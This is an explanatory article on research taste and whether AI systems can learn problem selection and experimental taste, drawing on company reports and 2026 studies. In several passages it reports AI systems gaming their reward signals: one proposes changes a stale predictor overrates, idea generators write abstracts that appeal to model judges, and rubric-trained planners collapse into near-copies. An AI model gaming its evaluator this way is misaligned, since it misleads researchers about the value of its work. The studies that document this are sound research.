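# Research taste and problem selection as a barrier to automating research

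## What research taste is and why it matters for automating research

Research taste is the judgment that researchers use to choose problems, design experiments and decide which results matter when no rule gives the answer. A supervisor uses it to steer a student away from a question that will lead nowhere, or to ask for one more experiment before believing a surprising result. The term comes up often in discussions of whether artificial intelligence (AI) can automate research. AI systems now do a large share of the technical work in machine learning, the field that builds them, and some companies in the field are trying to automate the rest. How far they get depends partly on whether AI can acquire research taste or make progress without it.

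### Definitions

Writers disagree about how much of research the term covers. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the machine-learning researcher Chris Olah used it narrowly, to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he also included choosing a good approach to a problem. He called the rest of being a good researcher technique, or execution, which means skill with vials and pipettes for a chemist, and programming well and knowing how to train models for a machine-learning researcher.

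Neel Nanda's series of posts on doing research, *How I Think About My Research Process*, defines taste much more broadly, as the intuitions and judgments behind every open-ended decision in a project, where there is no obvious way to find the right answer. These decisions include choosing the problem, telling an interesting anomaly from noise, designing an experiment that separates two explanations, and picking out the claim that readers most need to hear. Nanda prefers the broad definition because he thinks good judgment is a fairly general skill, so getting better at one part of it often helps with the others. If he is right, an AI system that learns to design good experiments is also on its way to choosing good problems, but if he is wrong, it could become excellent at designing experiments and still choose problems poorly.

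Nanda also separates tactical from strategic taste, mainly by how fast feedback arrives. Tactical taste is used to design an experiment or read a plot, and a researcher often finds out within days, sometimes minutes, whether the judgment was sound. Strategic taste is used to choose a problem or major direction, where feedback can take months or years. Olah also notes that a real test of a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year.

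Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) offer a third definition in *TasteVal*, which aims to measure taste in AI systems. They divide taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Their test gives the AI system a problem and measures only the other two skills, which they call experimental taste.

That division gives the most useful terms. Problem selection is the part of research taste used to decide which questions are worth working on. Experimental taste is the part used to choose and interpret experiments once the problem is fixed. These correspond roughly to strategic and tactical taste, although deciding to abandon a project halfway involves both. Implementation is the technical work of writing code, debugging and running experiments.

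### Some terms from machine learning

The AI systems in this debate are mostly language models, which are programs trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps to improve its outputs. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of a research project by itself, typically a language model that can also read files and write and run programs.

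In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the behavior that scored well. Scoring is easy when a computer can check the answer, for instance by running a program against its tests. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a research question was worth asking. One substitute is a reward model, a second model that developers train to do the scoring, often from examples of what people preferred. Olah suggests a similar substitute to students, who can write down a list of research ideas and have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10. The mentor's opinion is quicker to get than the results of months of work, though less reliable.

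A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems with one another or with human experts.

### One project from question to conclusion

Researchers use taste to select problems. Suppose a researcher wants a small language model to work better in Swahili but has little Swahili text to train it on. She could study whether it would help to add machine-translated English text or to split Swahili words into different pieces, or how many times the model can train on the same text before repetition stops being useful. After an afternoon's thought, she chooses the last question because the answer might apply to many other languages and she can find it using small, cheap models. Another good researcher might have chosen translation.

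She then plans to train three copies of the model. One will read the Swahili text once, one four times and one sixteen times. She fills the rest of each copy's reading with English so that all three read the same amount, because otherwise a better score might only reflect more training. She also decides to train the first copy three times, from different random starting points, to see how much the scores vary by chance. All of these choices are matters of experimental taste. Writing the program that mixes the texts, launching the training runs and fixing a crash are implementation, and they fill most of the next three weeks.

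The test consists of 1,000 reading questions. The copy trained on the text once gets 41% right, the copy trained on it four times 48%, and the copy trained on it sixteen times 47%. Scores vary by about one point between repeated runs. These results suggest that repeating the text helps up to a point and then makes no difference. But she notices that the third copy answered every question in one group of 50 correctly, which is odd for a model that gets about half the test wrong. She decides to spend a day investigating because she suspects that the training text contains the passages behind those questions and that the model has memorized them. Both the decision and the suspicion belong to experimental taste. Searching the text for the passages, deleting any she finds, and retraining all the copies is implementation again.

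The new scores are 41%, 47% and 44%. Sixteen readings now look worse than four, by more than chance would readily explain, which changes her conclusion. She now has to decide how much to claim, having tested only one language and one size of model. She can publish the modest result, use far more computing power to test whether it holds for a large model, or drop the subject. This is again a decision about problem selection.

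*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, breaks down the work of a leading AI company in a similar way. It lists more than sixty tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. In the Swahili project, building and running were implementation, while deciding, designing and analyzing required most of the taste. The list divides tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, especially finely because people disagree about those tasks.

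Taste and implementation overlap, because a programmer given a vague request has to make small research decisions to write any code. To separate the two, Jaffe and Sherburn restrict the AI system being tested to describing experiments, and a second system writes and runs the code. Before the code is written, a monitor checks each description, partly to make sure it leaves no research decisions to the second system.

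### How much of the work AI already does

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports Epoch AI's interviews with eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities. They broadly agreed on which work would be automated first but disagreed about how soon. All eight expected engineering to drive automation over the following five years. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that this work was quick. Coding and debugging took far longer and remained central even for senior people.

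Their forecasts for those five years ranged from agents helping slightly to agents doing nearly all the coding. Two predicted that agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-language description. Based on how these two said they spent their time, that could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one interviewee called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The remaining four fell in between. The obstacles they named included unreliability, weak open-ended planning and a lack of novelty. One interviewee asked what to conclude when an agent reports that a new method has failed, since either the method or the agent could be at fault.

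Two years on, the boldest of those forecasts nearly describes ordinary work at the leading companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026, its AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Its model sped the code up about 3 times in May 2025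 and about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

AI has taken over much less of the judgment in research. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produce. That fraction is weak evidence by itself, since a decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence while the code for it runs to thousands of lines. Stronger evidence is that, over six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic describes the gap using stages of a career, in which a new employee repairs a broken export button, a more experienced one finds out why the network slows down under load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next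 quarter. Claude handles much of the first two kinds of work, but Anthropic reports that large gaps persist in choosing goals.

These measurements come from the companies themselves, but METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined one of the companies, Anthropic, for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most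 informative. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR thinks that AI produces the speedup mainly by assisting researchers, and that it cannot yet achieve anything major entirely by itself in the parts of model training that matter most.

As implementation gets faster, decisions that need judgment take up a larger share of a project's time. Suppose the Swahili project took fifteen working days, of which decisions took one and a half. If agents cut the other thirteen and a half days to one, the project takes two and a half days, which is six times faster, and decisions grow from 10% of the time to 60%. Even if implementation took no time, the project could go only ten times faster if the decisions took as long as before. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks in its own work. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*,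 Africa (2026) argues that in research on making AI systems safe, the returns to senior researchers with good taste rise sharply as execution gets easier.

Limited computing power also makes taste important. An agent can write the code for a hundred experiments in the time a person once needed for one, but each experiment still has to run on expensive chips, so a person or an AI has to choose which to run. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore define experimental taste by how much computing power a researcher needs to reach a given score, so a researcher with twice the taste needs half the computing power. By that measure, the best model in their test already beats their human experts. Forecasters of AI progress also include a number for taste in their models because computing power limits how many experiments can be run.

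### Where opinions divide

There are three competing views on whether research will continue to depend on human taste. The first is that AI systems can learn taste from feedback, as they have learned other skills, so the human advantage is temporary. The second is that taste is hard for AI systems to learn, because much of it has never been written down and feedback on the largest choices is slow and rare. The third is that search can replace taste, because a system that can test a vast number of ideas with few resources has little need to choose well beforehand.

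A person can hold more than one of them. It is consistent to think that AI will learn experimental taste soon and problem selection much later, or that search works in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and fails in fields where an experiment takes a year. The views part on these questions:

- Can a program compute whether an idea is interesting or new? Large-scale search needs some such measure to decide which of its findings to keep.
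- How much of scientific success comes from choosing well, and how much from luck, skill in execution or the sheer number of attempts?
- How well can experts or statistical models foresee which research will succeed? If even the best experts foresee little, AI systems have less to learn from them and also less to catch up with.
- How well do language models judge papers and proposals, and how well do they predict and choose experiments?
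- When research agents pick their own problems, are the problems any good?
- Can AI originate a new paradigm, meaning a shared framework that fixes which questions, methods and standards a field uses, or can it only work inside the existing ones?
- What happens when an automated system pursues a proxy, a measurable stand-in for research value such as citations or review scores?
- How much faster would AI research go if AI systems had good taste, and how much faster will it go even if they never acquire it?

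## The view that taste can be learned from feedback

People who expect AI systems to acquire research taste often reason from how people acquire it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Taste is largely prediction. A researcher with good taste foresees better than others which problems, experiments and results will turn out to matter.
2. Predictions improve with feedback.
3. Feedback on research exists in bulk, in citation counts, peer reviews, the decisions of journals and the ratings that experienced researchers can give.
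4. An AI system can take in far more of this feedback than one person does in a career.

If all of this is true, an AI system should be able to learn taste and might eventually have better taste than people. Nobody would have to write down what makes a problem good, because the system would learn this from enough examples of choices and their results.

Nanda supports the first half of the argument in his advice to new researchers. He thinks that talent matters but that people mostly learn taste, and he compares the process to training a neural network. A newcomer's intuition starts out poor and improves with examples, but slowly, because examples are scarce. He therefore tells students to collect more of them, for instance by guessing a mentor's advice before hearing it. If scarce examples are what limits people's learning, a system that can learn from hundreds of thousands of them has a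 large advantage.

Anthropic argues instead from AI's track record, suggesting that taste may be another skill that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes, solving linguistic riddles and reasoning about what other people believe. As early evidence, it cites a test built from 129 moments in its researchers' work with Claude when the researcher had gone off on a detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice was weak, so the scores do not show that the model has better judgment than the researchers, but the rise within five months suggests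 that this kind of judgment is improving. The test covers only next steps in projects already under way, so it mostly measures experimental taste.

Anthropic is less sure about problem selection. It says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce that judgment, and that more data and computing power may never turn a competent researcher into a great one. In a separate test of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, Anthropic's best model scored 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for its researchers. Anthropic thought future models could close the gap.

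### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) put the argument into practice in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. They draw on the philosopher David Hume's view that a standard of taste could emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and they treat citations as the verdict of a research community. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, has three stages.

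Tong and colleagues took 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv through 2024 and paired papers from the same narrow field and about the same date. Comparing raw citation counts across all papers would be misleading, because some fields cite more than others and older papers have had longer to collect citations. They treated the more cited paper in each pair as the better one, and kept a pair only if the gap was at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count. For example, they would keep a pair with 20 and 10 citations but drop one with 100 and 80. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

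The next stage trains a model called Scientific Judge. It reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons in writing and picks the one it expects to have more citations. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, whatever the reasoning, so citations serve as an answer key for judgments of taste, much as tests do for code. The model makes eight attempts at each pair, and training shifts it towards the attempts that scored above the average of the eight. If six are right, the average is 0.75, so training reinforces those six and discourages the other two. If all eight are right, the model learns nothing from that pair.

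The last stage trains a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. It reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up project. No answer key exists for ideas that nobody has carried out, so Scientific Judge serves as the reward model. Tong and colleagues consider it easier to compare two ideas than to score one alone, so they hold a round-robin tournament. The model writes several ideas for the same paper, the judge compares each idea with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

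rᵢ = Σⱼ s(i, j) / (G − 1)

Here G is the number of ideas, and s(i, j) is 1 if idea i beats idea j and 0 if it loses. The sum runs over all the ideas other than i. Four ideas need six comparisons. Suppose that A beats B, C and D, that B beats C and D, and that C beats D:

| Idea | Wins | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
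| C | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

Training makes the model more likely to write ideas like A and B and less likely to write ideas like C and D. Every comparison has exactly one winner, so the average reward is always one half, and four poor ideas can earn the same rewards as four excellent ones. The reward ranks the ideas but doesn't measure whether any of them is worth a year of work.

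### How well the judge predicts citations

Researchers usually measure such a judge by pairwise accuracy, which is how often it picks the better of two items. Random guessing scores 50%. Tong and colleagues use a stricter version that presents each pair of papers twice, in opposite orders, and gives credit only if the judge is right both times. Random guessing then scores 25%, and a model that always picks the first paper scores zero.

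On 1,000 test pairs, training raised the score of an open model with 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without training on the citation pairs. The eleven-pair difference could be due to chance, and GPT-5.4 was better on computer science while the trained judge was better on mathematics and physics. The result supports the argument that taste can be learned, since feedback raised a fairly small model to about the same score as one of the strongest general models of the time. However, it also means that a general model can predict citations about as well without this training.

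Scores rose with the amount of training data and with model size. In one family of models, they went from 61.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 81.5% at 32 billion. However, the smallest models' gains from training overstate how much their judgment improved. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 5.3% before training, far below random guessing, so it was probably choosing by position, and much of its gain may come from learning to answer consistently.

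The judge might also have done well because its base model had been trained on text about the famous papers in the test. To check this, Tong and colleagues used 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period that the training pairs covered. The 30-billion-parameter judge scored 83.1%, up from 71.7% before training. It scored 81.4% on the 194 pairs from September to December, after the base model's release, so memory cannot explain these results. But the citation counts date from July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 19 months old, so the test measures early reception rather than the long-term impact in the definition of taste.

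They then tested whether the judgment carries over to unfamiliar fields by training a separate judge on computer science alone. Its score across all the test fields rose from 69.7% to 76.4%, about half the improvement from training on every field. In physics, it rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% for the judge also trained on physics. An older model with 32 billion parameters did as well with computer science alone as with every field (81.8% and 81.5%), so the amount that transfers seems to depend on the model. None of the training data covered biology. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, the judge trained on all the other fields improved from 65.0% to 70.6%, a gain of nine pairs.

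Citation training also helped the judge predict other kinds of reception. On pairs of submissions to a machine-learning conference, it picked the one reviewers had rated higher 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8%. These pairs were fairly easy because each matched a paper from the top tenth of the ratings with one from the bottom tenth. The pairs in the main citation test were also fairly easy, since the two papers differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count. A researcher choosing among several sensible projects has to make finer distinctions.

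### Who judged the ideas

The evidence that Scientific Thinker produces good ideas is weaker. Tong and colleagues gave it 200 papers and compared its follow-up ideas with those of the same model before training. The trained version with 30 billion parameters won 81.5% of the comparisons, and 83.0% on another 200 papers from later in 2025. Training raised its average win rate against three leading models from other developers from 30.3% to 54.2%.

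A panel of three language models judged by majority vote whether the trained model's ideas or those of its earlier version would get more citations. No human expert rated the ideas and nobody carried any of them out, a limitation that Tong and colleagues acknowledge. When they tested the panel on pairs of published papers, it picked the more cited one 84.4% of the time, but an abstract for a project that nobody has done may be harder to judge.

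Scientific Thinker still won 73.0% of comparisons with its earlier version when the judge used during training was a language model that had not learned from citations. Most of the gain over an even split therefore came from optimizing for what a language model already favored, and learning from citations added 8.5 points. Some of the gain may come from writing abstracts that appeal to language models. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) reports a similar improvement for another idea generator trained with a reward based on impact, also with language models as the evaluators.

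### Learning one researcher's taste

Citations average over a whole community, but good researchers disagree about what to work on. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a system on a single person's ratings. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 ideas, written by AI in response to 400 real research requests, on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores, then used it to train a small idea generator for that rater.

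On requests held back from training, the reward models ordered pairs of ideas as the first researcher had 76.6% of the time and as the second had 80.0% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Each researcher's reward model also predicted the other's ratings about 75% of the time. Reward models trained on the language models' ratings predicted the two researchers' ratings only 46% to 67% of the time, although they worked from somewhat different inputs. The two researchers had a good deal of taste in common, and the language models' ratings reflected less of it.

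The generated ideas were a modest success. In blind comparisons with ideas from GPT-4.1, a much older and weaker model than today's best, the researchers preferred those from their own generator in 19 and 17 of 30 pairs. Random choices would produce 19 or more about one time in ten. Gu and colleagues also tried to prevent ideas from earning high scores from the reward model without being better. A second model rewrote each idea in neutral language before scoring, and a third deducted points for faults such as false claims about earlier work or an impractical plan. One of the AI raters preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons with a version that lacked those deductions, but in only 51 of 76 with a version that lacked the personal taste score, so general quality control apparently mattered more than personal taste.

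Rating 2,000 ideas is a lot of work. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a general model of researchers' preferences and asked each of seven quantum researchers for only 15 comparisons. Two of the seven made opposite choices between the same proposals, but the general model alone still scored 0.680 on a measure of accuracy that gives more weight to confident choices. Adapting it to each person raised the score only to 0.693. With Tong and colleagues' judge as the general model, the adapted system scored 0.644.

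Unlike citations, personal ratings are available quickly and can cover ideas that nobody has tried. But they record what a researcher likes, including any mistakes in that researcher's judgment. When two researchers make opposite choices, their ratings cannot show which of them is right.

### From predicting reception to choosing well

These systems learn how people receive a paper or a proposal. The weakest step in the argument is inferring from this that they can learn which choices pay off.

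One difficulty is that abstracts usually report findings, which a researcher does not yet have when choosing a problem. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) come closer to the real decision by reducing published papers to short pitches containing only the research question and its theoretical framing. They trained models to predict from these pitches which of four tiers of journal had accepted the work. They object to using citations because these take years to build up, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and are unknown to anyone deciding whether to pursue an idea. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. In management research, their best model reached 59.2%, while leading models without this training averaged 31.1%. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members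 reached 41.6%, though each pitch had only about three votes. A research question and its framing therefore contain some information about the work's later reception. However, the models learned only from published papers, since abandoned projects leave no comparable record.

A paper's reception can also differ from its value. In the Swahili example, a paper on machine translation might attract more citations than one on how often a model can reread the same text, because more people work on translation. For the same reason, several other groups might have produced the translation result within a few months anyway. A researcher with good taste considers this, along with the project's cost and her own skills, but citation counts don't show what would have happened without the paper.

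Some features that predict citations have little to do with an idea's merit. In *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026) used patterns of activity inside two small language models, each corresponding to a recognizable concept, to predict whether a computer science paper was in the top or bottom quarter for citations. The useful patterns included signs that a paper was a survey of earlier work and the names of popular technologies such as cloud computing. McCoubrey and colleagues connect both to how easily other researchers find a paper. Tong and colleagues reduced such effects by pairing papers from the same narrow field, and their judge still improved by 8 to 12 points when they matched papers by author or by topic. That rules out the crudest shortcuts, but a judge could still favor surveys or fashionable methods within a topic. Training an idea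 generator on that judge would then reward the same features, and heavy optimization could further weaken the link between citations and value.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether a language model's ratings of new ideas agree with what researchers later did. Jiang had a model write 200 ideas about AI, some after searching literature from before June 2023 and some without a search, then looked for closely matching papers from the following 30 months. An idea scored highly if it matched a well-cited paper at a leading conference. A second language model rated the ideas written with and without a search almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, but those written with a search scored two and a half times as high on the match with later papers. Among the ideas written with a search, those the second model rated as more novel or more likely to have an impact tended to have somewhat lower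 match scores (correlations of −0.29 and −0.22).

Jiang's scoring favors conformity, since an idea too original for anyone else to pursue scores zero. *IdeaTaste* (2026) notes generally that matching a community's later choices is different from quality, but also reports that experts found AI proposals without a match less feasible than human papers without one. Jiang's rater was also not trained on citations, so Jiang's result does not refute Tong and colleagues' judge. It weakens the case for Scientific Thinker, which rests on other language models' assessments of its ideas.

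Proponents of this view can reply that people also learn from imperfect feedback. Students pick up taste from supervisors, reviewers and the reputations of published papers, and some become excellent researchers, so biased feedback does not make taste impossible to learn. This is a good reply, but students also find out whether their own ideas work, unlike a system trained only on how research is received.

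AI systems can get that kind of feedback when experiments take few resources to run. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a model that proposed changes to how other models are trained and was rewarded according to the measured results. Its ideas improved on average during training, but the best idea in each round did not, and the model settled on two simple changes that it proposed repeatedly. It had learned to avoid bad ideas, which is part of taste, but had not become better at finding exceptional ones.

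## The view that taste resists learning

People who think AI systems will struggle to acquire research taste can accept that taste is largely prediction and that predictions improve with feedback, but they doubt that enough of the right feedback exists. A model that proposes changes to a training program can soon find out whether they worked, but few important research choices give such quick feedback. Major choices provide few outcomes to learn from, luck heavily affects those outcomes, and some take decades to become clear. Much of what a learner would need is also never recorded. An AI system's ability to read far more than a person doesn't make up for missing records or for results that don't exist yet.

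### Too few outcomes

A judge who compares pairs of proposed projects and picks the one that turns out better only 55% of the time may still have good judgment. If luck and execution decide many outcomes, even someone who always recognizes the more promising project might do no better.

It takes a surprising number of outcomes to tell this judge from someone who guesses. A common statistical standard allows a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a guesser's accuracy differs from 50%, and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of independent outcomes needed is then roughly:

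n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.5)]² ≈ 780

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much a single right-or-wrong result varies, and the denominator is the judge's edge over guessing. Halving the edge roughly quadruples the number of outcomes needed:

| Judge's accuracy | Outcomes needed (nearest ten) | Years at two major projects a year |
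|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 390 |
| 60% | 190 | 95 |
| 70% | 50 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 10 |

A researcher who finishes two major projects a year for forty years has 80 outcomes, enough to identify a judge who is right about 66% of the time. Even this count overstates the evidence, because each outcome in the calculation is a comparison between two projects, and the researcher usually carries out only one of them.

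The calculation is about testing a judge, but anyone trying to learn taste faces a similar limit. If a rule of thumb such as "avoid crowded topics" improves a student's odds of success by five percentage points, a career is too short to find that out from successes and failures alone. But people can often see why a project failed, and a mentor can pass on lessons from other researchers' careers.

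An AI system can also pool the outcomes of thousands of researchers, as judges trained on citations do. This helps less than it would if outcomes within a field were independent. If a thousand papers on one method all do well because the method became fashionable, they provide little more evidence than one paper would about whether choosing the method was wise.

A more direct reply is to learn from experiments small enough to repeat thousands of times. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of doing this with experiments that train small language models. One run can take about 45 hours on a single advanced chip, and a typical course of reinforcement learning would need results for 25,600 proposed changes, which would cost more than $16 million. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predict most of the results and did only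 200 real runs.

Their much cheaper approach worked fairly well. On standard language models in tasks kept out of training, the trained system's proposals produced almost three times the average improvement of GPT-6 Sol's, even when GPT-6 Sol could consult 300 real results. Training also improved the best of every four proposals. However, the system beat GPT-6 Sol in only 52% of the situations tested, so its advantage came from large gains in some of them. It also did well on a family of models that wasn't used in training.

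The predictions remained useful only because Lin and colleagues kept adding real results. When the predictor relied only on the first 100 runs, its pairwise accuracy fell from 72% to 37%, worse than guessing, as the system learned to propose changes that the predictor overrated. With fresh runs, accuracy was still 61% at the end. Systems can therefore learn a good deal of experimental taste from quick experiments when a single number measures success. They have not yet learned problem selection this way, since people had already set the goal of lowering the models' prediction error.

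Many research choices have no quick experiment to learn from. According to *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026), the checking process itself then limits how much training data can exist, so better learning algorithms may not be enough. Some developers replace the missing results with a grader, which can supply as much feedback as they want but judges the plan rather than the result of the research. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model that learned to write research plans by having a frozen copy of itself check them against criteria extracted from published papers. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports similar training on about 300 proposals for AI safety research, with a language model acting as the expert reviewer. With longer training, the plans became near-copies of one another, and the developers had to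 stop the training by hand.

### Late verdicts

Some research waits decades for recognition. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that attracts little notice for years and then a burst of citations. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for such papers among 22 million published over more than a century. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, then measured how far the paper fell below the line on the way:

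B = Σₜ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations the paper received t years after publication, and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year. The sum runs from publication to the peak. If nobody cites a paper until its tenth year, when it peaks at 20 citations, it scores 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90, which puts it in the top 1% of the papers. A paper whose citations climb steadily to the same peak scores zero.

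The scores formed a continuous range, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, now a standard statistical method, scored near the top, and its citations began to rise sharply only in 2002. The 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete saw a similar rise beginning in 1994. A system that learned from the first few years of citations would have treated both papers as poor choices.

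Most papers instead have a single early peak in citations, and nearly 90% had already declined sharply from it when Ke and colleagues collected their data. Early citations are therefore a reasonable guide to later citations for ordinary papers, but not for some exceptional ones.

Better taste would not have revealed the value of every sleeping beauty. About 80% of the top thousand received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of conflict in a small group went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists began using its data to test algorithms that find communities. Nobody could reasonably have foreseen this use in 1977. Sleeping beauties are strong evidence that early feedback can mislead a learner, but they do little to show that human experts have foresight that AI lacks.

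Recent work shows that models can learn from delayed outcomes, at least when the delays are short. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,120 questions about past news events whose outcomes were already known, hiding everything published after each question's date. On questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the model's Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the model was barely better than that before training. Afterward, it beat a model seven times its size, which scored 0.211.

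Developers could replay past research decisions in the same way, but the events have to come after the model's original training text ends, because otherwise the answers may be in that text. The delay between a decision and its outcome therefore can't be longer than the time since the text ends. The news questions took only days to several weeks to resolve. Learning from outcomes that took twenty years would require a model trained only on text from before 2006, which would contain far less knowledge.

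The alternative is to wait for the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks AI agents about 500 questions each evening, saves their work, looks up the outcomes a day later and updates the model. Forecasts by three open models improved over successive rounds. If outcomes took five years to arrive, a model would probably be obsolete before it received its first reward.

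Waiting would be unnecessary if judgment learned on fast tasks carried over to slow ones. So far, evidence from tasks other than research is discouraging. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tested 16 leading models as buyers for a simulated food wholesaler over 90 days. In some versions, restaurants that received incomplete deliveries gradually cut their orders over the following weeks. Only three models earned more on average than a simple fixed rule, and all 16 earned at least $3,000 less than a program that followed expert practice. A closer study of nine models covered 323 runs with such customers. In 21% of these runs, the model wrote that its own short deliveries had caused orders to fall. In under 4% of the runs, it also protected every customer within three days of writing this.

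The three models that beat the rule (GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2) were among the most capable available, so general progress may help with slow tasks too. Training a smaller model directly on saved days from earlier runs also made it more consistent. In a business it had never seen, the share of its runs that lost more than $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Its average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase could easily be chance. Choosing a research program differs from buying vegetables in many ways, but in both, noticing a delayed effect helps little unless it changes the next decision.

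### Unseen alternatives and unpublished failures

A researcher who considers five projects and pursues one finds out how that one went, but nobody learns how the other four would have gone. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it means a record of decisions can teach a model to imitate a laboratory's taste without showing whether that taste was good. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, an essay from a technology investor, gives the example of a laboratory that never uses cryo-electron microscopy because it doesn't own the microscope. A model trained on that laboratory's records would learn that the technique is rarely worth choosing.

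A model can also make the opposite error and recommend a kind of project too readily. Suppose researchers attempt a certain risky kind of project only when they have an encouraging early result, which they leave out of the paper. Their projects often succeed, so a model trained on the papers recommends that kind of project to people without such a result.

The problem affects tests of taste as well as training. In Anthropic's comparison of its models with its researchers, the AI judge had to estimate how the models' proposals would have turned out, because nobody had tried them. As context for the models' 64%, Air Street Press reports that on 127 other occasions, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models improved on it only about 20% of the time.

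Publication adds a further bias, because journals mostly print successes. For example, a risky method might succeed in 20 of 100 attempts and a safe one in 80 of 100. If journals publish every success and one failure in ten, 20 of the 28 papers on the risky method will report success, so its success rate will appear to be 71% instead of 20%. The safe method's rate will appear to be 98% instead of 80%, a much smaller distortion. A model trained on these papers would underestimate the chance of failure, especially for risky projects. More papers would not help, because they would be selected in the same way.

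Attempts to publish failures have had limited success. The *Journal of Negative Results in Biomedicine* opened in 2002 and closed in 2017 after publishing about 200 papers. Its publisher said that other journals now accepted negative results, while Air Street Press suspects that few scientists wanted to write or read them. Magas notes in *Experimental Attempts in Electronic Lab Notebooks* that public collections of failed attempts from laboratory notebooks also remain scarce. Such a collection has to explain each failure as well, because an experiment too small to detect an effect does not support the same conclusion as one that was large enough and found nothing.

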